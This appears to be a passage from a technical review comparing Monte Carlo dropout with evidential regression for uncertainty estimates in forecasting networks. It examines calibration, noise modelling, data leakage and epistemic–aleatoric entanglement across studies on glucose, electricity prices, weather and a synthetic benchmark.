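At 30 minutes, the LSTM had a calibration error of 0.10 and a rank correlation of 0.15 with dropout, compared with 0.04 and 0.67 with evidential outputs. Results were very similar with the other choices of fourth signal. The tables show one value per model and no range over training runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large and consistent across networks.

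The evidential models also had lower relative errors. This may be partly because the t likelihood limits the influence of outliers and gives more weight to windows with a small predicted spread, which suits a measure based on absolute relative errors. The dropout and evidential LSTMs tied on a clinical measure, with 96.6% of 30-minute forecasts with step counts falling in the lowest-risk zone of an expert error grid.

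### The missing noise

Tan and McBeth trained the dropout models on squared error and used only the dropout spread as the uncertainty estimate. For the evidential models, they used the total standard deviation, which also includes the noise in the observations. The calibration test checks whether intervals contain observed glucose values, so omitting this noise put the dropout models at a disadvantage however well they were trained.

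The LSTM's dropout acts just before its last linear layer, so the exact variance formula for that case applies. Let $m$ be the true average of the outcomes that follow a window and $\sigma^2$ their noise variance. Averaged over outcomes as well as masks, the training loss for one forecast value becomes

$$
E\bigl[(y-\hat y)^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 + (m-\bar y)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k (w_k a_k)^2 ,
$$

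where $\bar y$ is the forecast without dropout and the last term is the squared dropout spread. The network's weights do not affect $\sigma^2$. With plenty of data, training therefore leads to the same weights and the same spread whether the noise has a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL or 30. With less data, the network fits some of the noise and the spread may respond to it, but nothing in the loss adjusts the spread to the right size.

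Noise grows with the forecast horizon. Zhu points out that meals, insulin doses and exercise can all occur within the next hour, and the input window does not contain them. If the dropout spread grows more slowly than the noise, the intervals become more overconfident at 60 minutes than at 30.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation $S$, but the forecaster reports $rS$. Averaging the gap between stated and observed coverage over all levels from 0 to 100% gives

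$$
\text{mean calibration error} = \left|\,\frac12 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r\,\right| .
$$

Solving for $r$ turns a calibration error into the ratio of reported to actual standard deviation. The next table gives this ratio for the dropout models with step counts as the fourth signal.

| Network | Dropout error, 30 → 60 min | Implied $r$, 30 → 60 min | Evidential error, 30 → 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|
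| LSTM | 0.10 → 0.21 | 0.73 → 0.49 | 0.04 → 0.02 |
| GRU | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.04 → 0.02 |
| Transformer | 0.09 → 0.20 | 0.75 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.007 |

The LSTM's relative error rose from 4.64% to 8.92% between the two horizons, a factor of 1.9. If the standard deviation of its errors grew by the same factor, the implied ratios mean the dropout spread grew by a factor of only about 1.3. The dropout variance would then account for 53% of the error variance at 30 minutes and 24% at 60 minutes, and the missing noise could account for all of the rest. These figures are rough because real glucose errors are not Gaussian and $r$ varies between windows, but they show that omitting the noise could explain the poor calibration even if the dropout spread is a sound epistemic estimate.

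The ridge results support this explanation. Ridge regression, which includes a noise term, was the least accurate model, yet at 60 minutes its calibration error was half that of the dropout LSTM. With step counts, its calibration error fell from 0.12 to 0.10 between the two horizons.

Ridge regression's intervals, by contrast, were too wide, probably because the model assumes constant noise. Suppose 80% of errors have a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL and 20% have one of 20 mg/dL. The overall standard deviation is 10 mg/dL, and a 50% interval based on it contains 71% of outcomes. The mean calibration error is about 0.12. Adding a constant to the dropout variance would therefore probably replace overconfidence with underconfidence. A noise output would be a much better repair because it can assign a small variance to a quiet night and a large one to the hour after a meal.

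### Why the evidential estimates rank errors so well

A missing constant would not explain the dropout models' low rank correlations, but the variance formula offers a partial explanation. The spread depends on the size of the units' contributions to the forecast, which need not be large when glucose is about to change direction. In Tan and McBeth's example plots, the evidential transformer's intervals widen at such turning points, while the dropout transformer's intervals often miss the measured values.

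Rank correlation also depends on whether the researcher pools the forecast steps. Errors grow from one step to the next, so an estimate can rank errors well just by being larger for later steps. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors rises in proportion to time, from 3 mg/dL at 5 minutes to 18 mg/dL at 30 minutes. An estimator that outputs these same six standard deviations for every window has a rank correlation of 0.52 when all the steps are pooled.

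Bayesian ridge regression is nearly such a program. It has 144 inputs, and 25 people wearing sensors for two weeks provide about 100,000 five-minute records. Uncertainty about the weights should therefore add only around 0.2% to the noise variance, so the reported uncertainty hardly changes between windows. Its rank correlation was still 0.48 at 30 minutes when step counts were included as an input, probably because Tan and McBeth pooled the forecast steps. If so, perhaps most of the evidential LSTM's 0.67 comes from differences in uncertainty between forecast steps, and only the rest from higher uncertainty on difficult windows. Computing the correlation separately for each forecast step would show whether this is the case.

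The same doubt applies to the correlation between uncertainty and clinical risk, which Tan and McBeth measured with the error grid's five risk zones. For 60-minute forecasts that used heart rate, the correlation was 0.33 for the evidential LSTM, 0.10 for the dropout LSTM and 0.32 for ridge regression. Ridge regression did almost as well as the evidential LSTM even though its uncertainty estimate hardly responds to the patient's situation.

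The missing noise can also distort the detection of low glucose. For example, one forecast might be 75 mg/dL with a dropout spread of 2, and another 85 mg/dL with a spread of 10. If a program treats the spread as the full standard deviation of a Gaussian, the probability of a level below 70 is 0.6% for the first forecast and 6.7% for the second, so the higher forecast ranks as more dangerous. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 15 to both changes the probabilities to 37% and 20%, which reverses the order. The dropout models' weaker detection of low glucose may therefore come partly from the same omission as their poor calibration.

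### The regulariser and its constant

Tan and McBeth did not use the original evidence penalty. Theirs comes from Tan, Wang and McBeth (2025), in *Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, which applied evidential regression to differential equations. The glucose version is

$$
|y-\gamma|\left[\alpha\log\frac{\beta_r}{\beta} + \log\Gamma(\alpha) + \gamma_e(\alpha-1) + \frac{\beta-\beta_r}{\beta_r}\right],
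$$

where $\gamma_e \approx 0.577$ is a mathematical constant and the modeller chooses $\beta_r$. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier, which for a fixed $\alpha$ is smallest at $\beta = \alpha\beta_r$. At that point it equals 0.55 for $\alpha = 3$, 0.06 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and 0 for $\alpha = 1$, so it also pulls $\alpha$ towards 1, where the variance becomes infinite.

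Because the penalty scales with the absolute error, it encourages large uncertainties most strongly where forecasts are worst. The dropout models' loss has no comparable term. The penalty may have contributed to the evidential models' high rank correlations, and training them without it would show how much it contributed.

The 2025 version multiplied the whole expression by $2\nu+\alpha$, which let the penalty influence $\nu$ directly. The glucose version drops this factor, so the preferred value of $\beta$ also determines $\nu$, and therefore the split between aleatoric and epistemic variance.

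That makes the choice of $\beta_r$ important. Tan and McBeth set it to the order of magnitude of the largest glucose value in the dataset, reasoning that the noise variance should not exceed the target's largest possible value. But variance has squared units, so this comparison depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the maximum is 400 mg/dL and $\alpha = 3$. The penalty then favours an aleatoric variance of 600, or a standard deviation of 24 mg/dL. In mmol/L, which much of Europe uses, the same maximum is 22.2 and the favoured standard deviation is 5.8 mmol/L, or 104 mg/dL.

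A constant $\beta_r$ as large as 400 could push the epistemic variance towards zero. For a forecast with $\alpha = 3$ and a total variance of 300 (mg/dL)², any $\beta_r$ of 200 or more has this effect. The numbers would differ for a network trained on rescaled glucose values, but the epistemic variance would still depend on $\beta_r$ in the same way.

Both papers also misstate a limit in the derivation. The reference distribution for the mean becomes uniform as its $\nu$ goes to zero and narrows to a single point as $\nu$ goes to infinity, but both papers say it becomes uniform as $\nu$ goes to infinity. The error does not affect the final formula, because the reference distribution takes its $\nu$ from the network.

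Tan and colleagues offer some evidence that the 2025 penalty improves on the original. In their one-dimensional test, a 95% band contained the exact solution at 96% of points with the new penalty and 79% with the old. In two dimensions, it did so at 93% and 89% of points. However, the band includes the estimated noise and the exact solution is noise-free, so a well-calibrated band should contain the solution more than 95% of the time. The old penalty's bands were clearly too narrow, but 96% does not prove that the new penalty's bands are well calibrated. The tests also did not include the glucose version of the penalty, which omits the factor of $2\nu+\alpha$.

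### Readings that contain the future

The glucose data have another problem that affects every model. Hidalgo and colleagues recorded glucose every 15 minutes and filled in the five-minute values by linear interpolation. If the sensor reads 120 mg/dL at 12:00 and 150 at 12:15, the processed file contains 130 at 12:05 and 140 at 12:10, which a program can calculate only after it has the 12:15 reading.

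A window that ends at 12:05 therefore reveals the next two values, because the network only has to continue the line from 120 through 130 to reach 140 and 150. A window that ends at 12:10 reveals the next value, and one that ends at 12:00 reveals nothing. The network can learn which case applies because bends earlier in the window show where the real readings lie. Over a 30-minute horizon, the input determines on average one in six of the values to be forecast. If Tan and McBeth used the processed glucose series, as their five-minute sampling suggests, all their accuracy figures are somewhat too good, and the models could not match them on a real monitor.

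The leak may also widen the gap between the two methods. An evidential network can learn that its errors are almost zero for the revealed values and predict a tiny variance there, which improves both its likelihood and its rank correlation. Dropout has no comparable mechanism for shrinking its spread on those values. A researcher could remove the leak by ending every input window on a real reading and scoring only the forecasts for later real readings.

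### What the comparison supports

For these patients and these networks, the total uncertainty from an evidential layer was a much better guide to forecast errors than the dropout spread alone. This matters because many people who apply Monte Carlo dropout to a trained network use that spread alone as their interval. Between the two programs as Tan and McBeth built them, the evidential one is the better choice.

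The study does not compare the epistemic estimates. Its scores use the total evidential uncertainty, which could be calibrated even if the epistemic part were meaningless. It also does not test the models on inputs unlike the training data, since every test patient appears in that data and the test days are presumably similar to the training days. Nor does it test whether evidential regression outperforms dropout with a noise output, which is the comparison most practitioners need.

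Two extra versions of each network would fill much of this gap: one with dropout and a noise output, and one with a noise output but no dropout. If the version without dropout matched the evidential network, the benefit would come from predicting a variance for each window, and the four evidential parameters would have added little. Withholding a few whole patients from training would show whether either epistemic estimate rises for a new patient. With only 25 patients, the researcher would have to rotate which ones are withheld, as Fang and colleagues did with river basins, to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of a few unusual patients.

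## Other published comparisons

Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*, compared evidential regression with Monte Carlo dropout on electricity prices. They used dropout with a noise output, a version the glucose study did not include. The 90% intervals contained 87% of outcomes for dropout and only 13% for the evidential network, though an error in calculating the intervals could explain much of the gap.

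### Electricity prices

The networks forecast all 24 hourly German prices for the next day from 151 inputs: past prices, forecasts of demand and renewable generation, and the day of the week. They are feed-forward networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, so they process the past prices all at once rather than step by step. Lebedev and colleagues trained them on data up to November 2022, tuned the settings on the following year and tested on the year after that.

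The simplest network has a Gaussian noise output and no dropout. The dropout version adds dropout masks after both hidden layers and mixes the Gaussians from 30 forward passes. The evidential version uses the original loss of Amini and colleagues. The table gives averages over ten training runs, in euros per megawatt-hour. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) here is half the quantity defined earlier, as is common in this field.

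| Model | Mean absolute error | CRPS | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise output only | 17.2 | 6.39 | 81.5% | 58.8 |
| Ensemble of ten | 16.6 | 6.09 | 85.8% | 62.9 |
| Dropout and noise output | 16.1 | 5.90 | 87.4% | 61.4 |
| Evidential | 15.9 | 7.51 | 13.4% | 6.4 |
| Evidential, conformal intervals | 15.9 | 5.91 | 87.7% | 61.6 |
| Linear model, conformal intervals | 12.7 | 4.67 | 91.4% | 52.8 |

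Dropout improved on the noise output alone. Its intervals were only 4% wider, but its forecast errors were 6% smaller, so much of the better coverage came from better forecasts rather than a larger uncertainty estimate. Ten passes gave a CRPS of 5.92, almost as good as 30 passes.

The evidential network had the lowest error of the neural networks but by far the worst intervals. On this scale, a single-number forecast scores half its absolute error, so the evidential network's point forecasts alone would score 7.97. With its predicted distribution included, it scored 7.51, which is only slightly better.

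Lebedev and colleagues suggest that training may have stalled because the gradient vanishes when $\alpha$ is close to 1, the problem that Ye and colleagues tried to fix. But $\alpha$ was probably about 2, judging by the interval widths. On average, the 50% intervals are 2.26 euros wide and the 98% intervals 11.08 euros, a ratio of 4.9. A t distribution would give a ratio of 8.5 with $\alpha = 1$ and 5.1 with $\alpha = 2$.

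Confusing the scale of the t distribution with its square is another possible cause, and it fits the numbers better. The paper calls $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$ the scale, but it is the squared scale. The networks use standardised prices, for which the scale is well below 1, so using the square by mistake would make the intervals too narrow. For example, if the training prices had a standard deviation of 110 euros and the correct scale was 13 euros, or 0.118 standardised units, the square would be 0.014, or 1.5 euros. With $\alpha = 2$, the 90% interval would shrink from 55 euros to 6.6, close to the 6.4 in the table. The mistake would not affect the accuracy of the forecasts, because the training loss uses a separate formula. Only the code could confirm it, and until someone checks, the 13% coverage is weak evidence against evidential regression.

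Conformal prediction corrected the intervals. Without using the network's own uncertainty estimate, it extends the 90% interval above and below the forecast by the 90th percentile of recent absolute errors for that hour of the day. The corrected evidential intervals therefore do not depend on $\nu$, $\alpha$ or $\beta$. With the dropout network's forecasts, the same procedure gave a CRPS of 5.94, compared with 5.90 for the network's own distribution. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the dropout network gained little here from being able to widen its intervals on difficult days.

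The linear model beat every neural network. Lebedev and colleagues think this may be because it is refitted before every forecast, whereas the networks' training data end a year before the test begins. For this market, keeping the model up to date probably mattered more than the choice between dropout and an ensemble.

Lebedev and colleagues also simulated a battery owner who trades only when the lower limit for the day's highest price exceeds the upper limit for its lowest price, after allowing for storage losses. With 70% intervals, dropout earned 8.4% more than the noise output alone, and the ensemble 3.7% more. Profits eventually fell as the interval level rose, because wide intervals ruled out most trades. The test did not include the evidential network.

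### Recurrent forecasters

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) added a noise output to a GRU and compared dropout with two kinds of ensemble. They forecast monthly US electricity production (397 values) and daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne (3,650 values). The GRU reads 12 values and forecasts the next five by feeding random samples back in as input. They used a dropout rate of 0.1 throughout and did not tune it.

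One ensemble consists of ten separately trained GRUs. The other, BatchEnsemble, has ten members that share one weight matrix $W$ in each layer. Member $k$ multiplies the layer's input by its own vector $r_k$ and the output by its own vector $s_k$, then adds its own bias:

$$
\bigl(W^{\top}(x \odot r_k)\bigr)\odot s_k + b_k .
$$

BatchEnsemble's ten vectors stay the same for the whole sequence, like a held dropout mask. BatchEnsemble learns these vectors, whereas a dropout mask is random, so training can fit each member's forecasts to the data. Each member adds few weights because the members share all weights other than the vectors.

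BatchEnsemble had the lowest forecast error on both series, closely followed by the separate GRUs. Dropout tied for last with a single GRU. The uncertainty results were less one-sided:

- Dropout had the worst negative log-likelihood on electricity production but beat the single GRU on temperature.
- Its calibration was similar to that of the separate GRUs on electricity production and to that of the single GRU on temperature.
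- When the researchers kept only each method's most certain forecasts, dropout's errors generally fell, so its uncertainty did carry some information. But the errors stayed higher than those of both ensembles.

Both series are small. A fifth of the electricity data is about 79 months, and the five random seeds measure variation between training runs, not between test periods. The untuned dropout rate is another weakness. The study is reasonable evidence that ensembles forecast better than dropout in a small GRU, but weaker evidence about calibration.

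Blørstad and colleagues also split the variance into its two parts, though only for feed-forward networks on tabular data. They predicted California house prices and diabetes progression. For the shifted versions of both datasets, they moved examples with extreme values of two important inputs from the training set to the test set.

| Data | Dropout, aleatoric | Dropout, epistemic | Separate networks, epistemic |
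|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, familiar | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| House prices, shifted | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.386 |
| Diabetes, familiar | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Diabetes, shifted | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.001 |

In three of the four rows, dropout's epistemic variance exceeds the aleatoric variance by 0.001 or 0.002. This would happen if the code added random noise to each pass before computing the variance across passes. On familiar data, the aleatoric variance should instead be larger, since a noise output trained with dropout already includes the variance from the masks.

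If the noise did enter twice, the correct epistemic figures would be about 0.002, 0.126, 0.001 and 0.002, much closer to those of the separate networks. Dropout would then appear to detect the shifted house prices well. The GRU results should not have this problem, because they use the variance of whole sampled paths, which contain the noise once.

An older study found a wider gap between dropout and ensembles. Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *Comparison of Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Learning in Time Series Regression*, trained small LSTMs to forecast fine-particle pollution in Beijing and air pressure, using data from the previous 12 hours. The table shows results for one-hour forecasts, and lower values are better throughout.

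| LSTM version | Pollution: calibration error | Pollution: NLL | Air pressure: calibration error | Air pressure: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise output only | 0.28 | 8.04 | 0.29 | 6.70 |
| Dropout | 0.29 | 8.59 | 0.34 | 10.51 |
| Ensemble | 0.17 | 1.61 | 0.17 | 1.56 |

As in the glucose study, the dropout networks were trained on squared error, so the spread of their predictions contains no noise estimate. The missing estimate cannot be the only problem here, because the LSTM with a noise output did almost as badly on the pollution data.

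All these likelihoods are poor. The paper's score is the average of $\log\sigma^2 + (y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, so a forecaster that always reported a variance equal to its mean squared error would score the logarithm of that error plus 1. The dropout LSTM's mean squared error on pollution was 0.41, so this constant variance would have scored 0.11 instead of 8.59. For the ensemble, it would have scored −0.08 instead of 1.61. Provided that the likelihood and the mean squared error use the same standardised units, every LSTM in the table would have scored better with a constant variance than with its own uncertainty estimates.

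Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro also extended the forecasts to 12 hours and checked whether errors grew while calibration stayed stable, as they hoped. None of their six LSTM versions showed this pattern on pollution, but the dropout LSTM did on air pressure. The study is useful mainly as a warning that a recurrent network does not automatically become less certain about later steps.

Dijkstra's (2024) master's thesis, *Forecasting Pedestrians Movement Paths and its Uncertainties using Evidential Neural Networks*, compared evidential regression with dropout and ensembles in recurrent models that put intervals around the future paths of pedestrians in public places. On two standard datasets, ETH and UCY, the evidential network gave the best uncertainty estimates and needed much less computation to run. Dijkstra studied only total predictive uncertainty, citing the proof by Bengs and colleagues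 that the usual losses cannot separate its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

The thesis also adds a new penalty to the evidential loss, derived from the definition of a confidence interval. Because the thesis evaluates the methods by their intervals, the penalty may give the evidential network an advantage that has little to do with its four parameters. Adjusting the width of every method's intervals on held-out paths before testing would make the comparison fairer.

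### Weather data

Schreck, Gagne and colleagues (2023), in *Evidential Deep Learning*, used feed-forward networks to compare evidential learning with Monte Carlo dropout (100 passes) and two kinds of ensemble (20 networks each) on two weather problems. The first was to classify winter precipitation as rain, snow, sleet or freezing rain from the temperature, humidity and wind at heights up to 5 km. The second was to estimate friction and heat exchange between the ground and the air from four measurements at a site in the Netherlands.

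Schreck and colleagues conclude that the evidential networks rivalled the standard methods in accuracy and robustly quantified both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The conclusion about accuracy is easier to test. They judged the uncertainty by its calibration and its correlation with forecast errors, and a model can do well on both measures even if it divides the uncertainty arbitrarily between the two kinds.

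The test data were also fairly similar to the training data. For the Dutch site, Schreck and colleagues grouped measurements from 2003 to 2017 by day and randomly assigned the days to training and testing. A test day could therefore fall between two training days with similar weather. For precipitation, they held out all data after July 2020, which is a harder test.

The precipitation labels come from volunteers, some of whom reported snow or sleet in air well above freezing. Early networks trained on these reports assigned a non-negligible probability to frozen precipitation in warm air. Schreck and colleagues then removed reports of frozen precipitation where the surface wet-bulb temperature, which accounts for cooling by evaporation, was above 3 °C. For a network trained on the uncleaned reports, these errors would appear as aleatoric uncertainty, even though better labels would remove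 them.

### Tests with known uncertainty

None of these datasets reveals the true uncertainty of a forecast. Wizgall and colleagues built a benchmark in which they could calculate it. They define uncertainty as posterior risk, the expected loss of a forecast averaged over all the functions that remain plausible given the training data. For a forecast $\hat y$ and squared error, it has three parts:

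$$
\underbrace{E_f[\sigma_f^2(x)]}_{\text{noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_f[f(x)]}_{\text{posterior variance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bigl(\hat y - E_f[f(x)]\bigr)^2}_{\text{deployment gap}} .
$$

Here $f$ ranges over the plausible functions, and $\sigma_f^2(x)$ is the noise variance under $f$. The noise is the aleatoric part, and the posterior variance and the deployment gap together form the epistemic part. The deployment gap is the squared distance between the forecast and the best forecast possible from the same data.

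Suppose three equally plausible functions put the average glucose level after some window at 110, 120 and 130 mg/dL. The posterior variance is 67. If a network forecasts 130, the deployment gap is $(130-120)^2 = 100$ and the epistemic uncertainty is $67 + 100 = 167$. The posterior variance alone would miss the network's error. The distance from the true function alone would miss the uncertainty about which function is true. If the true average is 130, that distance is zero, even though 110 and 120 were equally plausible given the data.

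Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and replaced the outcomes with synthetic ones so that they could compute the plausible functions. They drew each function from a known distribution (a Gaussian process, a sum of decision trees or a small Bayesian neural network) and added noise of known size. Combining the 13 datasets with three kinds of function, four kinds of noise and two patterns of training data gave 312 tasks, each with ten random seeds.

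The benchmark compares 17 methods by the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty. The dropout and evidential networks are feed-forward and have the same basic design. The dropout network has a Gaussian noise output and uses 128 forward passes, with a dropout rate between 0.05 and 0.35. The evidential network uses the original loss, with $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.3. Both networks got 30 rounds of tuning per task.

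Wizgall and colleagues estimate that with ten dropout passes, random error limits the variance's rank correlation with the truth to about 0.7, even if the underlying spread is perfect. The limit rises to about 0.97 with 128 passes and does not apply to evidential networks.

Average correlations across the methods ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The evidential network was one of the two worst methods on both, and dropout fell between the best and worst. The best methods were based on Gaussian processes. For epistemic uncertainty, the top three and bottom two methods were the same for all three kinds of function. Every method tracked the posterior variance better than the full epistemic uncertainty, as expected, since they measure only the spread of their own forecasts.

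The tuning may have contributed to the evidential network's poor result, even though it was fair. It favored settings that gave a good likelihood for the total variance, but the likelihood does not determine how the evidential outputs divide that variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts. Dropout gets the epistemic part from the masks and the aleatoric part from a separate output, so the same tuning constrains its split somewhat more.

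Wizgall and colleagues also measured entanglement, which is how much the two estimates rise and fall together. Accurate estimates should be somewhat correlated, because noisy data make a function harder to learn. In the benchmark, the true posterior variance and the true noise had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The last two columns show how far each method's correlation exceeds the true correlation, under two definitions of epistemic uncertainty.

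| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess, full epistemic part | Excess, posterior variance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Evidential decision trees | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

If posterior variance is the target, dropout's aleatoric and epistemic estimates are only slightly more entangled than they should be. The excess entanglement is about twice as large for the evidential network, and for the decision trees the two estimates rank the inputs identically. The trees output the same four parameters as the network, so the problem is not specific to neural networks. The two estimates differ only by the factor $\nu$, which evidently varied too little in the trees to change the ranking.

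The penalty $\lambda|y-\gamma|(2\nu+\alpha)$ makes matters worse because it lowers $\nu$ more strongly where the data are noisier. If the forecast is right and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average absolute error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$, so the penalty's average gradient with respect to $\nu$ is about $1.6\lambda\sigma$. This gradient is four times as large when $\sigma$ is 20 mg/dL as when it is 5 mg/dL, even if both noise levels are equally common in the training data.

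### Red wine as an unseen input

Wizgall and colleagues used wine data to check whether detecting unseen inputs is a good test of epistemic uncertainty. They trained each method on 11 chemical measurements of white wines and asked whether its epistemic estimate was higher for red wines than for other white wines. Most red wines have measurements far from those of the white wines, so they repeated the test on red and white wines at matching distances from the training data. The matched red wines differ from the matched white wines mainly in how their measurements combine. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance level.

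| Score | All wines | Matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Dropout | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Evidential network | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Classifier trained to tell the wines apart | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Dropout detected the distant red wines well, but so did a simple distance calculation without a neural network. When the distances were matched, dropout did no better than chance. The evidential network was indistinguishable from chance in both tests, and its results varied a good deal between tasks.

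An accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty can score low in the matched test. Where the researchers could compute the true posterior variance exactly, it was only 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the white ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.64. A perfect epistemic estimate would therefore have scored far below the trained classifier. The ensemble scored close to 0.64, but it tracked the true uncertainty among white wines less well than the best Gaussian-process methods, so choosing a method by the matched test would have led to the wrong choice.

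Adding the aleatoric estimate to the score reduced the AUROC for most neural networks. This supports using the epistemic estimate alone to detect unseen inputs, provided it has passed a test like this one. The experiment covers only one pair of datasets, and the matched version has only 134 wines of each colour.

### Keeping different inputs apart

Researchers use spectral normalisation to stop a network from giving unfamiliar inputs nearly the same internal features as familiar ones. It limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which helped the networks in the benchmark preserve differences between nearby inputs.

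Spectral normalisation raised the evidential network's correlation with the full epistemic uncertainty by 0.11 and with the posterior variance by 0.15. Strong weight decay, another way to restrain the weights, raised them by only 0.02 and 0.04. Spectral normalisation hardly changed dropout's correlations. Wizgall and colleagues point out that dropout measures disagreement between passes, whereas an evidential network computes its uncertainty from a single set of features.

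That explanation may be incomplete for the evidential network. Across tasks, larger improvements in distance preservation were not associated with larger improvements in its epistemic estimate. Spectral normalisation also roughly halved its forecast error. Since $\nu$ depends on the errors that accumulate during training, a better fit could improve the estimate separately from any effect of distance preservation. Reporting $\nu$ throughout training, with and without spectral normalisation, would help distinguish these explanations.

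### Why the rankings differ

| Study | Network | Data | Noise model | Uncertainty tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebedev and colleagues | Feed-forward | Electricity prices | Gaussian for dropout, t distribution for evidential | Total | Evidential intervals far too narrow, dropout's slightly too narrow |
| Blørstad and colleagues | GRU | Electricity production, temperature | Gaussian | Total | Dropout behind ensembles on error and ranking, mixed on calibration |
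| Foldesi and Valdenegro-Toro | LSTM | Pollution, air pressure | None for dropout | Dropout spread, treated as total | Dropout far behind the ensemble |
| Dijkstra | Recurrent | Pedestrian paths | Evidential distribution | Total | Evidential ahead of dropout and ensembles |
| Schreck and colleagues | Feed-forward | Precipitation type, surface fluxes | Class probabilities or Gaussian for ensembles, evidential distribution otherwise | Mainly total | Evidential comparable with standard methods |
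| Wizgall and colleagues | Feed-forward | 13 tables with synthetic outcomes | Gaussian for dropout, t distribution for evidential | Each part separately | Evidential near the bottom, dropout in between |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies test different quantities. Evidential regression did well in the pedestrian, weather and glucose studies, whose scores mostly concern total uncertainty. It did badly in the benchmark with known answers, which scores aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Pasini and colleagues found the same contrast within their study of gas demand. These results are compatible because the likelihood does not determine how total uncertainty is divided between the two. The electricity study is the exception because its evidential network failed on total uncertainty, but a possible mix-up over the scale makes that result hard to use.

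How well dropout ranks depends partly on whether it includes a noise model. It did poorly on pollution, air pressure and glucose without one. Among the neural networks forecasting electricity prices, dropout with a noise model had the best intervals before conformal adjustment, but its results in the small GRUs were mixed. Dropout rates and tuning also differed, so the noise model is unlikely to explain all of the variation. Still, when a paper reports that evidential regression outperformed dropout, the first thing to check is whether dropout had a noise model.

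How good a method looks also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Ensembles usually matched or beat dropout in these studies, so a comparison that omits them can make the better of two mediocre methods look like a good choice. For electricity prices, even the ensemble performed worse than a linear model that is easy to refit every day.

### What carries over to sequences

The entanglement of the evidential estimates should carry over to an LSTM or GRU, since it comes from the output layer and the loss.

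Dropout results transfer less reliably to recurrent forecasters. The feed-forward networks used on electricity prices and in the wine test apply dropout throughout the network. If a recurrent forecaster applies dropout only before its last layer, the spread of its predictions could respond quite differently to the same unfamiliar input.

A red wine at a matched distance in the wine test resembles a glucose window with ordinary readings in an unusual order. Dropout failed on such wines, which is a reason to test unusual sequences separately rather than assume that a network that detects extreme readings will also detect them. An LSTM might do better because it processes the order directly, or worse if the order has little effect on its forecasts.

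Sequences also pose a problem that tabular data does not. Wizgall and colleagues could treat their rows as independent, but two neighbouring glucose windows share 35 of their 36 readings. A thousand such windows contain much less information than a thousand independent rows, so the true epistemic uncertainty is higher than one would expect from the number of windows. A random split would also put near-copies of the training windows in the test set. Splitting by time, as Lebedev and colleagues and Blørstad and colleagues did, avoids most of this overlap.

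The benchmark's finding on spectral normalisation is the hardest to transfer to recurrent models. Spectral normalisation may help an LSTM keep similar input windows apart, but it cannot preserve large distances between inputs, because the hidden state is bounded. The benchmark's residual networks add each block's input to its output, so they don't have this bound. A recurrent version would need its own test, with both extreme readings and ordinary readings in unfamiliar orders.

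## When the two signals diverge

No published study appears to have measured how closely dropout and evidential estimates of epistemic uncertainty agree on one recurrent forecaster. Tan and McBeth built both methods into the same LSTM, but they compared each uncertainty with forecast errors, and they used total uncertainty for the evidential network. *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction* (2024) applies both methods to the same 3D image network and also correlates each uncertainty with the errors. These comparisons don't show whether the methods agree, because two estimates can correlate equally well with the errors and still be highest for different predictions.

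The expected pattern of agreement therefore has to be inferred from the formulas and from experiments that mostly used feed-forward networks. In the table, the dropout signal is the variance of the mean forecast across masks, and the evidential signal is $\beta/(\nu(\alpha-1))$ after training with the original loss.

### One change at a time

| Change | Ideal signal | Dropout, predicted | Dropout, observed | Evidential, predicted | Evidential, observed |
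|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data from the same source | Falls on average | Stays about the same at a fixed rate | Flat in small regressions, usually falls in image tasks | No set response to sample size | Rose in one regression, flat or falling in image classification |
| More noise in one region | Rises in proportion to the noise variance | May rise if the network has a noise output | Rises with noise, including in an LSTM | Rises more than in proportion | Higher on the noisy side of an artificial curve |
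| Sparse region | Rises | Rises only if units combine in a new way | Flat in simple gaps, higher for distant river basins (LSTM) | Rises only if the network learned slowly there | Little rise for missing gas customers, jumps for rerouted ships (LSTM) |
| Input outside the range | Keeps rising | Levels off as the hidden state saturates | No recurrent test | Levels off, possibly at a low value | No recurrent test, rises or falls in feed-forward networks |
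| Higher dropout rate or $\lambda$ | No change | Rises for every input | Sensitive to the rate, mostly in classification | Rises as $\nu$ falls | Rose outside the range of one curve |
| Different seed | Little change | Some change | Varied by about 40% in one regression | Large change, because early errors affect $\nu$ | Varied by about 50% in the same regression |

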